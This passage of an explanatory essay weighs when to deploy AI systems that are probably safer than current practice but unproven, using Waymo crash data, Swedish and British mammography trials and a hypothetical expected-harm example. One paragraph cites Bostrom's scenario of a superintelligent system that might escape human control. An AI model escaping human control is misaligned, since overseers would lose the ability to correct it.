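# When to deploy an AI system that is probably safer than the status quo but unproven

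## The decision and the terms it is stated in

Some AI systems do work that people now do, such as driving a taxi or reading an X-ray, where mistakes can injure or kill. For several of these systems, the evidence suggests that they make fewer harmful mistakes than people do, but it doesn't yet rule out that they make more. Someone then has to choose between using the system now, which might save lives or cause more deaths, and keeping the existing practice while better evidence comes in. Decision theorists, ethicists and regulators faced versions of this choice long before AI, with new drugs and nuclear reactors, for example, and much of their disagreement applies to AI too.

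The *status quo* is the practice, usually human performance, that continues if nobody deploys the system. A system is *unproven* if the best estimate is that it is safer than the status quo, but there is too little evidence to rule out that it is worse. A system with years of data can still be unproven.

### Three cases

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The company says its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). But on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways, though not from city streets. Three of them had driven into a closed construction zone, and another had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard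 to public safety". Waymo replied that the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

AI has been tested in breast screening against a proper control group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial, MASAI, that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). In one group, two radiologists read each image. In the other, software sorted the images, sent some to one radiologist and some to two, and marked suspicious areas. The researchers counted interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, so the best estimate is 12 per cent fewer interval cancers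 with AI. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are also compatible with 18 per cent more. On this measure the system closely fits the definition of unproven. The evidence is firmer for the share of cancers that screening caught, which was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without.

In the third case, the system has no track record. Suppose a company could build an AI system that far surpasses human researchers and would soon cure most diseases, but might also escape human control. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares launching such a system to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think disaster is almost certain and want a global ban. No trial or mileage record can settle that dispute in advance, and a failure might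 harm the people who would have to fix it.

### Waiting, and the other options

Waiting can cause harm too, and Bostrom's main complaint about the debate over advanced AI is that people treat it as neutral. He notes that disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day, so the choice is "between different risky trajectories". The same applies on a smaller scale to the other cases. The UK government's *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* gives figures of around 2.1 million breast screens a year in Britain, which help to prevent about 1,300 deaths. If reading with AI would prevent more (finding more cancers does not guarantee it), then some women will die because of each year of delay, since women screened this year cannot use next year's method. Nobody will be able to identify these women, just as nobody can point to the crash that a robotaxi would have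 avoided.

Waiting can still be reasonable. Bostrom allows that a patient may sensibly put off an operation if a better surgeon is on the way. A year of delay can produce evidence or a safer system, but it may achieve nothing if nobody uses the time to learn. Whether a delay justifies the harm people suffer in the meantime therefore depends a good deal on what is done during it.

There are three broad options:

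- Full deployment puts the system everywhere the status quo now operates.
- Staged deployment gives it to a limited group or area first and widens its use as evidence arrives.
- Waiting keeps the status quo in place, with or without further testing.

Britain has chosen staged deployment for mammograms. The University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes a trial called EDITH, in which about 30 screening centres will randomly assign women to standard reading or to one of two ways of using AI. At least one human expert looks at every image, and any woman can opt out. The plan is to include 660,000 women, two thirds of them in the AI groups. The trial will last three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), so AI would help read roughly 7 per cent of the country's screens in that time.

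A staged deployment can also be reversed. In August 2026 a second California regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, approved Waymo's safety plan for a wider service area in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The freeway ban followed three months later. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which produces evidence during the pause.

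### The running example

The numbers in real cases are disputed, so a hypothetical case is useful. Suppose the status quo kills 100 people a year, and a new AI system doing the same work would kill either 60 people a year, with probability 0.7, or 130, with probability 0.3. In *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval*, the economist Charles Manski describes a similar choice between an old and a new medical treatment. Experience has shown how well the old treatment works, but nobody yet knows how well the new one does, and a new group of patients needs a decision each period.

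The *expected harm* of an option is the average of the possible harms, each weighted by its probability. For full deployment that is

0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 130 = 42 + 39 = 81 deaths a year.

Waiting leads to 100 deaths a year, and deploying leads to 19 fewer on average, so a decision-maker who minimizes expected harm deploys.

| Option | Deaths a year if the system is better (0.7) | Deaths a year if the system is worse (0.3) | Expected deaths a year |
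|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 60 | 130 | 81 |
| Deployment to a tenth of the population | 96 | 103 | 98.1 |
| Waiting | 100 | 100 | 100 |

This rule clearly favors deployment. The probability that the system is worse than the status quo would have to rise from 0.3 to 4/7, or about 0.57, before waiting was equally good. Someone who thought the system slightly more likely to be worse than better would still deploy it, because the possible gain (40 lives a year) is larger than the possible loss (30 lives a year). Many people will be reluctant to accept that conclusion, but not because they dispute the arithmetic.

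The figure of 81 probably troubles them because it is not one of the possible outcomes. The system will kill either 60 people a year or 130. A decision-maker who follows the rule has a 30 per cent chance of replacing a familiar practice with one that kills 30 more people every year, until somebody notices and withdraws it. Those deaths would also be traceable to a decision in a way that deaths under the status quo are not.

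Judged on one year's deaths, staged deployment is barely better than waiting. Covering a tenth of the population limits the extra deaths in the bad case to 3 a year, but it also saves only 4 of the 40 lives that full deployment would save in the good case. The argument for it has to rest on what people learn in that year and what they do next, which the table leaves out.

### Risk, ambiguity, regret and reversibility

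The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five common meanings of "risk". Engineers often mean an expected harm, such as the statistically expected number of deaths from an accident, a usage that spread from an American reactor safety study of 1975. In that sense, the risk of the system in the example is 81 deaths a year. Decision theorists more often say a decision is made "under risk" when the decision-maker knows the probabilities. Risk has the decision theorists' meaning when it is contrasted with ambiguity.

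*Ambiguity* is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The example has none because it stipulates probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but real decisions nearly always have some. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that probabilities are clearly known only in textbook cases with fair dice and coins, and that people who treat a practical decision as one under risk have chosen to simplify it. A regulator may hear from one expert that the chance the system is better is 0.9 and from another that it is 0.4, and have no agreed way to choose between them. In the example, those two estimates would lead to opposite decisions.

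In decision theory, an option's *regret* is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have in the same state of the world. If the system is deployed and proves worse than the status quo, the regret is 30 deaths a year, because there are 130 deaths instead of the 100 there would have been under waiting. If the system is not deployed and would have been better, the regret is 40. Two rules that both sound cautious therefore lead to opposite choices between full deployment and waiting. Someone who wants to keep the largest possible regret small will deploy, while someone who wants to keep the largest possible death toll small will wait, since 130 is more than 100.

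A known problem with considering only the worst possible toll is that its probability makes no difference. A possible 130 deaths count the same whether their probability is 0.3 or 0.001. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves a related result for problems in which even unlimited data would leave the effect of a new treatment partly unknown. In these problems, a planner who maximises worst-case welfare keeps the status quo whatever the data show. Such a rule is hard to reconcile with running trials, which are run because their results might change the decision.

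*Reversibility* concerns whether people can go back. Waymo's freeway service was reversible because human drivers were still there when the state withdrew permission and the cars left the freeways. Adoption is irreversible when nobody can withdraw the system even if it proves worse. A health service might gradually reach this position if it stopped training radiologists once the software seemed good enough. An irrecoverable failure is more serious still, because it is so large that it leaves nobody able to correct it. Individual deaths are permanent in every case, including the deaths that come from waiting, so reversibility here refers to whether the policy behind them can change.

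### How good, how sure, and who decides

Arguments about unproven systems often run together three questions that need different kinds of answer.

How good a system is and how sure anyone can be of that are separate questions. The first is answered with estimates: 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, 81 expected deaths against 100. The system in the example has the same expected harm as one that will certainly kill 81 people a year, but only the system in the example could turn out worse than the status quo. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a similar doubt when he told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Earlier versions drove many of the 270 million miles, so even an entirely accurate record could be an unreliable guide to the car now on the road.

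Deciding how much certainty to require is partly a choice about where to put the burden of proof. 张 (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, relays a University of Cambridge statement that Britain's National Health Service will change its screening only if evidence shows that reading with AI is as safe and effective as current practice. That test is stricter than minimising expected harm, which requires only a favourable best estimate. With the figures in the example, a service that waited for proof would lose an expected 19 more lives a year during the wait than one that deployed, but it would avoid the 30 per cent chance of making things worse.

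Safety data cannot settle who is entitled to decide. The developer usually knows the system best but also profits from deployment. A regulator can speak for people outside the transaction, but it sees less of the evidence and gets much of it from the developer. Users can sometimes decide for themselves, up to a point. A woman in the EDITH trial can refuse AI reading, and a passenger can hail a different cab, but a pedestrian crossing in front of the cab has no such choice. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, distinguishes individual risks, which people more or less choose, from societal risks, which others tend to impose on them. She treats the conditions for imposing a risk as an ethical question separate from how the risk is measured. Advanced AI may expose everyone to risks they cannot opt out of.

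A 2026 lawsuit shows how easily these questions get mixed together. The Teamsters (2026), the truck drivers' union, sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles over rules that permit the testing of heavy driverless trucks. The union argues in the suit that the department's process for making the rules was so flawed that they must be struck down, but its public case opens with the dangers of Waymo's robotaxis. Whether the process was sound and whether the trucks are safe are separate questions, and answering one would not settle the other.

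The running example doesn't specify who decides, and it is simpler than any real decision. Later sections change its features one at a time. Someone has to estimate the figures of 60 and 130, and the human benchmark of 100, the rate of human-caused harm with which the system's record is compared, can also be hard to determine. The loss of 19 lives a year grows with the length of the delay. There may be many possible futures instead of two, with no agreed probability for any of them. The system can reach some people before others. Many people also care whether the victims are statistics or identifiable patients, and whether the 60 people the system kills would have been safe under the status quo. The example also assumes that somebody can switch the system off and that it can kill at most 130 people a year.

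## How much evidence shows that a system is safer than people

The running example assumes figures that somebody has to estimate. For driverless cars, the obvious method is to compare their death rate over a long distance with that of human drivers. But deaths per mile are so rare, even with ordinary drivers, that a fleet can drive for years without showing whether it is safer. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculates how far a fleet would have to drive to show this. Its human benchmark is the American average for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

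### Miles without a death

The simplest case is a car that has never killed anyone. Suppose it has the same small chance F of a fatal failure on every mile, whatever happened on the miles before. It gets through one mile safely with probability 1 − F, and through n miles with probability (1 − F)^n, which for a very small F is almost exactly e^(−Fn). A tester who wants confidence C that the car is no worse than people needs a clean record so long that a car at the human rate would achieve it with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

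n = −ln(1 − C) / F.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that it causes fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, a system would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That distance is −ln(0.05), which is about 3, divided by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance, and about one time in twenty they would cause none by luck alone.

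That is the minimum distance. If the car kills one person along the way, the same reasoning raises it to about 435 million miles. The distance is much longer if the car is only modestly safer than people, because the tester then has to distinguish between two similar death counts. Kalra and Paddock consider a car that is truly 20 per cent safer. Over roughly 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the car about 43. Chance typically moves a count of 43 up or down by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is only just enough to pass the usual 95 per cent test, and the car would still fail half the time. Giving it an 80 per cent chance of passing takes 11 billion miles. For a car that is 5 per cent safer, the figure is 215 billion.

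Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the distances shrink by a factor of about 70. Kalra and Paddock give these distances, all at 95 per cent confidence:

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if the car has no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
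| The car's own rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent below the human one, with an 80 per cent chance of passing | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, which would need 12.5 years for the 275 million miles and about 500 years for the 11 billion. Developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, they concluded, and they recommended pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in. (RAND later modelled how many lives such a wait might cost, in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*.)

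The arithmetic still holds, but fleets have grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo's driverless cars had driven about 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and they drove roughly 50 million more in the next three months. Most of that driving was commercial service, so the evidence that might justify deployment has come largely from cars already deployed.

A big improvement is also much easier to demonstrate than a small one. If a car caused 80 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers do, it would have a better than 80 per cent chance of passing after about 580 million miles, according to an exact version of the calculation. Waymo might drive that far within two years.

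### What Waymo's record shows

The figure of 82 per cent fewer injury crashes comes from data Waymo released in September 2026, covering 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities through June. The company compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and counts every crash regardless of fault. On the same comparison, its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. The crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The human rates come from police records, which Waymo weights towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

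Multiplying Waymo's rates by its mileage turns the percentages back into numbers of crashes:

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious-injury crashes: people, expected | Serious-injury crashes: Waymo | Injury crashes: people, expected | Injury crashes: Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9 | 1 | 180 | 52 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 32 | 2 | 553 | 55 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | 167 | 58 |
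| Austin | 21.1 | 4 | 0 | 68 | 11 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 2 | 0 | 56 | 7 |

Waymo's total of three serious crashes is a small number from which to estimate a reduction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so compared with the 58 or so crashes expected of people, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent. For injury crashes, of which Waymo had 183, the interval for the reduction is 79 to 85 per cent. Both intervals account only for chance in Waymo's count and treat the human rates as exact, which they certainly aren't.

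In July 2026, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) published an outside check, *Rise of the machines*, with a comparison covering 2021 to 2024. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Their main problem was that companies had to report even contacts too trivial for an ordinary driver to mention. So they read the written account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. Including doubtful cases, they kept 22 per cent of the 736 crashes across all companies.

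Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio of the two rates is 0.32 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with a known nonfatal injury, the ratio is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32), but this is based on only 14 Waymo crashes. Teoh and colleagues admit that the judgments about what people would report are subjective. They also had to take the mileage from Waymo, because nobody else records it.

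Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin figure means almost nothing because it comes from two crashes in 0.56 million miles, which is compatible with anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Eighteen months later, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and had 11 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 68. The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss because it is based on 25 crashes. Its weakness probably has more to do with the human drivers in the comparison than with the cars.

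### Choosing the human benchmark

Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city itself, where streets are dense and crashes are frequent. As a result, Teoh and colleagues used a benchmark of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while Waymo's own analysis used 6.71.

Part of that gap comes from a correction for under-reporting. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, and Waymo raises the human rate to match. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, this accounts for nearly all the difference between the two benchmarks. In San Francisco it only raises the rate from 1.27 to about 1.9, and most of the remaining gap presumably comes from where in the area the cars drive. Waymo's weighting seems reasonable, but the overall result depends heavily on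 it, because San Francisco supplies nearly 60 per cent of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars supposedly avoided. Without that city, the overall reduction falls from 82 to 73 per cent.

Waymo's latest injury rate, 0.67 per million miles, is 55 per cent lower than the uncorrected human rate of 1.49 in the IIHS study. This comparison is deliberately harsh on Waymo, which counts any alleged injury, though the years and cities don't quite match. Waymo's injury rate therefore seems to be lower than the human rate, but how much lower depends on choices about the human data that reasonable researchers make differently. For serious injuries, Waymo doesn't correct the human rate for under-reporting, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

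Both comparisons exclude freeways, where 22 per cent of the human crashes happened, but they control for speed less well. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. Without mileage figures for each kind of road, nobody can tell how much this difference affects the results. The Swedish breast-screening trial avoided such problems by randomising, but nobody has done the same with car journeys.

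The result also depends on which human drivers the system is compared with. The average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. According to figures cited by Kalra and Paddock, alcohol plays a part in 41 per cent of fatal crashes, so a car could beat the average and still be more dangerous than a sober driver paying attention. Teoh and colleagues regard both comparisons as legitimate, since the average reflects how people drive and a sober, attentive driver shows how well they could. The average is the more natural choice for a deployment decision, because drunk and distracted drivers are part of the status quo. Strictly, though, the benchmark should be whoever would otherwise have driven those particular trips, which makes the average the wrong comparison for a passenger who would otherwise drive home sober. Often the alternative is a taxi or ride-hailing driver, and Waymo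 points out that no public data give such drivers' crash rates across a wide range of outcomes.

No one has measured the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers, because no one records how many miles they drive. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in its own research, but can't derive a crash rate from it. If these drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would be 64 per cent lower than theirs, compared with 82 per cent lower than the average. To match Waymo, their rate would have to be less than a fifth of the average.

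Insurance data indicate that Waymo's safety record is not simply a result of its cars being newer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the latest cars with driver-assistance features.

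Two smaller problems can distort the comparison in opposite directions. A typical crash involves almost two vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed cars per mile with human *crashes* per mile makes Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous as it should. But about half of the Waymo cars that crashed in the IIHS study were empty, so there were fewer people to injure, which can make Waymo look safer. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that crashes in which one deployed also fell by 82 per cent.

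A mistake in the benchmark can reverse a decision when the margin is thin. In the running example, the new system is expected to cause 81 deaths a year, compared with an assumed 100 for people. If the true human figure were 80, deployment would add one death a year on average. The human figure also changes over time, which is why Kalra and Paddock call human performance "a moving target." American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

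### Deaths and rare disasters

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving driverless cars in the reports through 2024, but this is weak evidence that the cars are safer than people. Human drivers in the same places had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, so they would have had about one over Waymo's 50 million miles. Cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have none over that distance one time in three.

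At the same human rate, people would have had about six fatal crashes over the 271 million miles to June 2026. Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for fatal crashes because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its three serious crashes include any fatal ones, so it had at most three fatal crashes, not counting any whose police report it couldn't get. The difference between three and six could easily be due to chance.

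Later deaths will complicate the count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) cites a police account of a death in Dallas in August 2026, in which a car hit a man and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. A rule that ignores fault counts such a crash against the driverless car, just as it would against a human driver in the same position. Such cases are common among less severe crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, many of which involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Ignoring fault is still the better rule for measuring total harm, since a good driver also avoids some crashes that other people start.

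There is a fairly good case for using the injury figures in place of the missing evidence on deaths. The software can't be drunk or tired, and Waymo designs it to keep to the speed limit. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But the developer ran these simulations itself, and they began from crashes that humans had caused, so they can't show whether the software would make fatal mistakes that a person wouldn't.

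The statistics also assume that crashes happen independently of one another. Human drivers have different weaknesses, but every car in a fleet may run the same software, so one bad update or cyberattack could affect them all on the same day. Evidence about the risk of such a disaster should be counted in years of service rather than miles. Waymo opened its public service in Phoenix in 2020. Using years in the zero-failure formula, six years without a fleet-wide disaster rule out only a rate higher than one every two years.

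### Software updates and new cities

Waymo adds up the miles driven by all versions of its software, which is the weakness Reimer pointed to. It responds that recent driving makes up most of the total, and that it puts each new release through a separate internal safety assessment before using it. A better answer, at least for common harms, is that Waymo's cars drive enough miles to check one recent period by itself. Over the 50 million miles of a single quarter, human drivers would have had about 190 injury crashes, which is plenty for such a check, but only about ten serious ones. Waymo could therefore replace a release that made serious crashes somewhat more likely before anyone had enough data to notice the increase.

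An update can also break one behavior, or fail to fix it, while barely changing the average. In June 2026, Miller reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo cars had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported school-bus violations under federal review happened after the software fix meant to prevent them.

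What a record of safe driving proves depends partly on what people already had reason to believe. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, criticizes Kalra and Paddock for treating a car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. The writer, whose research group reworked the problem, considers it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence developers already had.

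In the running example, suppose the car's death rate is either 60 or 130 per cent of the human rate, and someone gives the lower rate a probability of 0.7. After 275 million miles without a death, that person should raise the probability to 0.95. Someone who started at 0.3 should reach only 0.78, and may still reasonably hesitate. Changing the software or moving the cars to a new city weakens the evidence for both of them, and the mileage doesn't show by how much.

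A new city starts with very little evidence of its own. Driverless cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, so cars with a serious-crash rate well above the human one could also have had none. Insurers handle a similar problem with credibility weighting. They start from what they know about similar drivers and give a new customer's own record more weight as it grows. Someone judging a driverless fleet in a new city could do the same, starting from the fleet's record elsewhere, though none of the five cities gets much snow.

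### The optimiser's curse

Even an unbiased estimate of a system's safety tends to be too favourable if somebody chose the system because of that estimate. The decision analysis paper *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem. Suppose an agency tests five systems, all exactly as safe as a status quo that kills 100 people a year. Each estimate is right on average but typically off by 20 deaths in either direction, so the lowest of the five will average about 77. If the agency picks the system with the lowest estimate, it will expect about 23 per cent fewer deaths, but the actual death rate will stay the same.

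The lowest estimate is the one most likely to have benefited from luck, so choosing it turns random error into bias, even if nobody cheated. The same problem affects every system described as probably safer but unproven, because a system fits that description only if its best estimate is favourable. A regulator who approves all such systems will find that, as a group, they perform worse than estimated.

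The remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before the test, and to move it further when the test was noisier. Suppose the agency had expected systems of this type to average about 100 deaths a year, typically varying by about 20. A test result of 60 with a typical error of 20 should then be adjusted to 80. If the 60 in the running example were an unadjusted result of this kind, the adjustment would raise the expected toll of deploying from 81 to 95 deaths a year. Deployment would still be the better choice, but it would lose most of its advantage.

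The correction hardly matters for Waymo's injury record. With 183 crashes, the noise is only about 7 per cent of the estimate, so the correction would be small even if Waymo had been the luckiest of several companies. It matters much more for results based on less data. The Swedish screening trial estimated 12 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI, but the estimate is imprecise. Someone who expected beforehand that such changes would shift the rate by 15 per cent or so either way should expect a reduction of about 6 per cent. The same caution applies to a number picked from a table because it is the best, such as the 100 per cent fall in serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles. The winner's curse also affects developers who test many versions of their software and release the one with the best score.

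### Where "unproven" still fits

Waymo's cars are no longer unproven for injury crashes on ordinary city streets in all five cities. For serious injuries, they are no longer unproven in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, but they are still unproven in Atlanta. Austin is borderline, because the cars had no serious-injury crashes there and human drivers would have had about 3.6. For deaths, the cars are unproven everywhere.

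Waymo's cars are unproven on freeways too, where the company says it has driven too little for a comparison. The 82 per cent figure was therefore no argument against California's decision to bar the cars from freeways in November, because it comes from different roads. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, was careful to say in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

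None of this evidence applies to other companies. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because its competitors publish little or nothing about their mileage. The limited data on Cruise, a former competitor, were less encouraging. They judged 35 per cent of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough for an ordinary driver to report, against 18 per cent of Waymo's, and thought Cruise's driverless cars were at fault somewhat more often. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

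Researchers can still compare the kinds of crashes that different companies have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does so for every company that files federal reports, but without mileage data it can't establish how often any of them crashes. A company whose mileage outsiders don't know doesn't yet meet even the definition of unproven, because they have no best estimate of its safety.

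## The argument from the cost of delay and the precautionary reply

Waymo may have to drive for another year or two before its record of deaths can show whether its cars are safer than people. Ordinary crashes will go on killing people in the meantime. Supporters of early deployment build an argument on deaths like these, and it applies to any system that is probably safer but unproven:

1. Waiting leaves the present harm in place.
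2. The system's expected harm is lower than that of the status quo.
3. A death that someone allows by waiting counts as much as a death that someone causes by deploying.
4. Early deployment does not spoil the later adoption of safer systems.

Whoever is in charge should therefore deploy the system now.

### What a year of delay costs

The boldest version of the argument comes from a blog post by Brad Templeton, *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*. He estimates that delaying driverless cars by a year would lead to 10,000 to 20,000 more deaths in the United States and 300,000 to a million more worldwide. He wrote after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, when there were far too few driverless cars on the road to save thousands of people in a year.

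His figures depend on how he expects the fleet to grow. Suppose it starts at 0.25 per cent of its eventual size and doubles every year, reaching full size after about nine years. If it starts a year late, then in every later year it is only as big as it would otherwise have been a year earlier. These shortfalls add up to one full year of driving by the finished fleet. They are largest near the end of the growth, so most of the deaths caused by the delay happen about a decade later.

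Templeton imagines a mature fleet that drives a trillion miles a year and kills 2,000 people, where human drivers would have killed 12,500. Delaying that fleet by a year would therefore lead to 10,500 more deaths. An early fleet 80 times as deadly as human drivers would kill about 100 people in its first 100 million miles. He concludes that even reckless deployment would save lives overall if it made the mature fleet arrive sooner.

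This goes further than the four premises, because it would justify deploying a car that is worse than people today. It also depends on the car eventually becoming much safer. Templeton admits that if it never does, the deaths along the way achieve nothing. He assumes too that a late start delays everything by a full year, although a safer car launched later might spread faster. He thinks this unlikely, but nobody can rerun history to check. (RAND's estimates, which a later section covers, use many possible futures instead of one growth curve.)

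The present harm may also shrink without any new system. American road deaths per mile fell by more than a third in the two decades to 2013. Conner (2026), in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, blames the remaining deaths largely on roads and laws that encourage lethal speeds, which governments could change. This possibility makes the first premise less exact, but it is a weak reason to wait because a city can lower its speed limits and admit robotaxis in the same year.

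The evidence supports the second premise well for injuries on the city streets where Waymo has driven most. But for a system with little data, the true advantage is probably smaller than the estimate because of the optimiser's curse.

### Causing a death and allowing one

If a driverless car runs someone over, its developer has arguably caused a death, but if the developer doesn't release the car and a drunk driver kills someone, the developer has at most allowed one. Most people think causing harm is worse than allowing it. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* illustrates this with a driver who can reach five drowning people in time only by running over an injured man lying in the road. Nearly everyone thinks the driver must not do it, even though four more people would survive.

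Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, reject the distinction between doing and allowing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes James Rachels's argument for their side. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds him already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

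Warren Quinn replied that the two men can be equally wicked even if killing is harder to justify. Neither has any justification, so comparing them can't show how strong a justification each act would need. A developer does have a justification, the lives its system would probably save, and has to ask whether it is strong enough.

Suppose a death that someone causes counts *w* times as much as a death that someone allows. In the running example, the result depends on which deaths count as caused:

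- If every death involving the system counts, deployment scores 81*w* against 100 for waiting. Waiting is better once *w* is above about 1.23.
- If only the extra deaths in the bad case count, the expected loss from deploying is 0.3 × 30*w*, or 9*w*, and the expected gain is 0.7 × 40, or 28. Waiting is better only if *w* is above about 3.1.

The drowning case suggests a weight above five, which would rule out deployment on either count. But the man in the road was in no danger until the driver chose that route. A pedestrian in San Francisco already faces danger from human drivers, and the robotaxi replaces that danger with one that is probably smaller. This is more like the trolley case, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Many people think the bystander may do so, although Judith Jarvis Thomson, who devised this version,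 later decided otherwise.

Frances Kamm varies the case by putting five people on each track. The bystander clearly shouldn't divert the trolley then, so even in trolley cases causing harm needs more justification than allowing it. This suggests that a developer shouldn't deploy a self-driving car that is only as safe as human drivers, but might be justified in deploying one that is safer.

Families for Safe Streets, an American campaign group, asks for far more. According to Conner, it says driverless cars must be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and never worse than them in any of the conditions the cars are approved for. The first requirement has the same effect as counting each death the car causes as ten. Waymo's cars would meet it for serious-injury crashes but not for injury crashes in general, which they reduced by a factor of five to six.

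Conner rejects a lower bar because it would mean accepting thousands of avoidable deaths. This is persuasive if a strict rule makes developers improve their cars quickly. If the rule only keeps decent cars off the road, the avoidable deaths continue. In the running example, the rule would exclude even a system certain to kill 60 people instead of 100.

### Whether the distinction binds a regulator

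The law professors Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argued that the distinction between causing deaths and allowing them makes little sense for governments. They assumed for the sake of argument that each execution deters about 18 murders, and concluded that a state could not then refuse to execute anyone on the ground that it would merely be allowing the murders. In their view, a government can't simply leave people alone as a private person can, because it always has some policy in force and so is always deciding what to permit. Officials also can't appeal to the freedom to lead a private life, which is one reason for not requiring individuals to help strangers.

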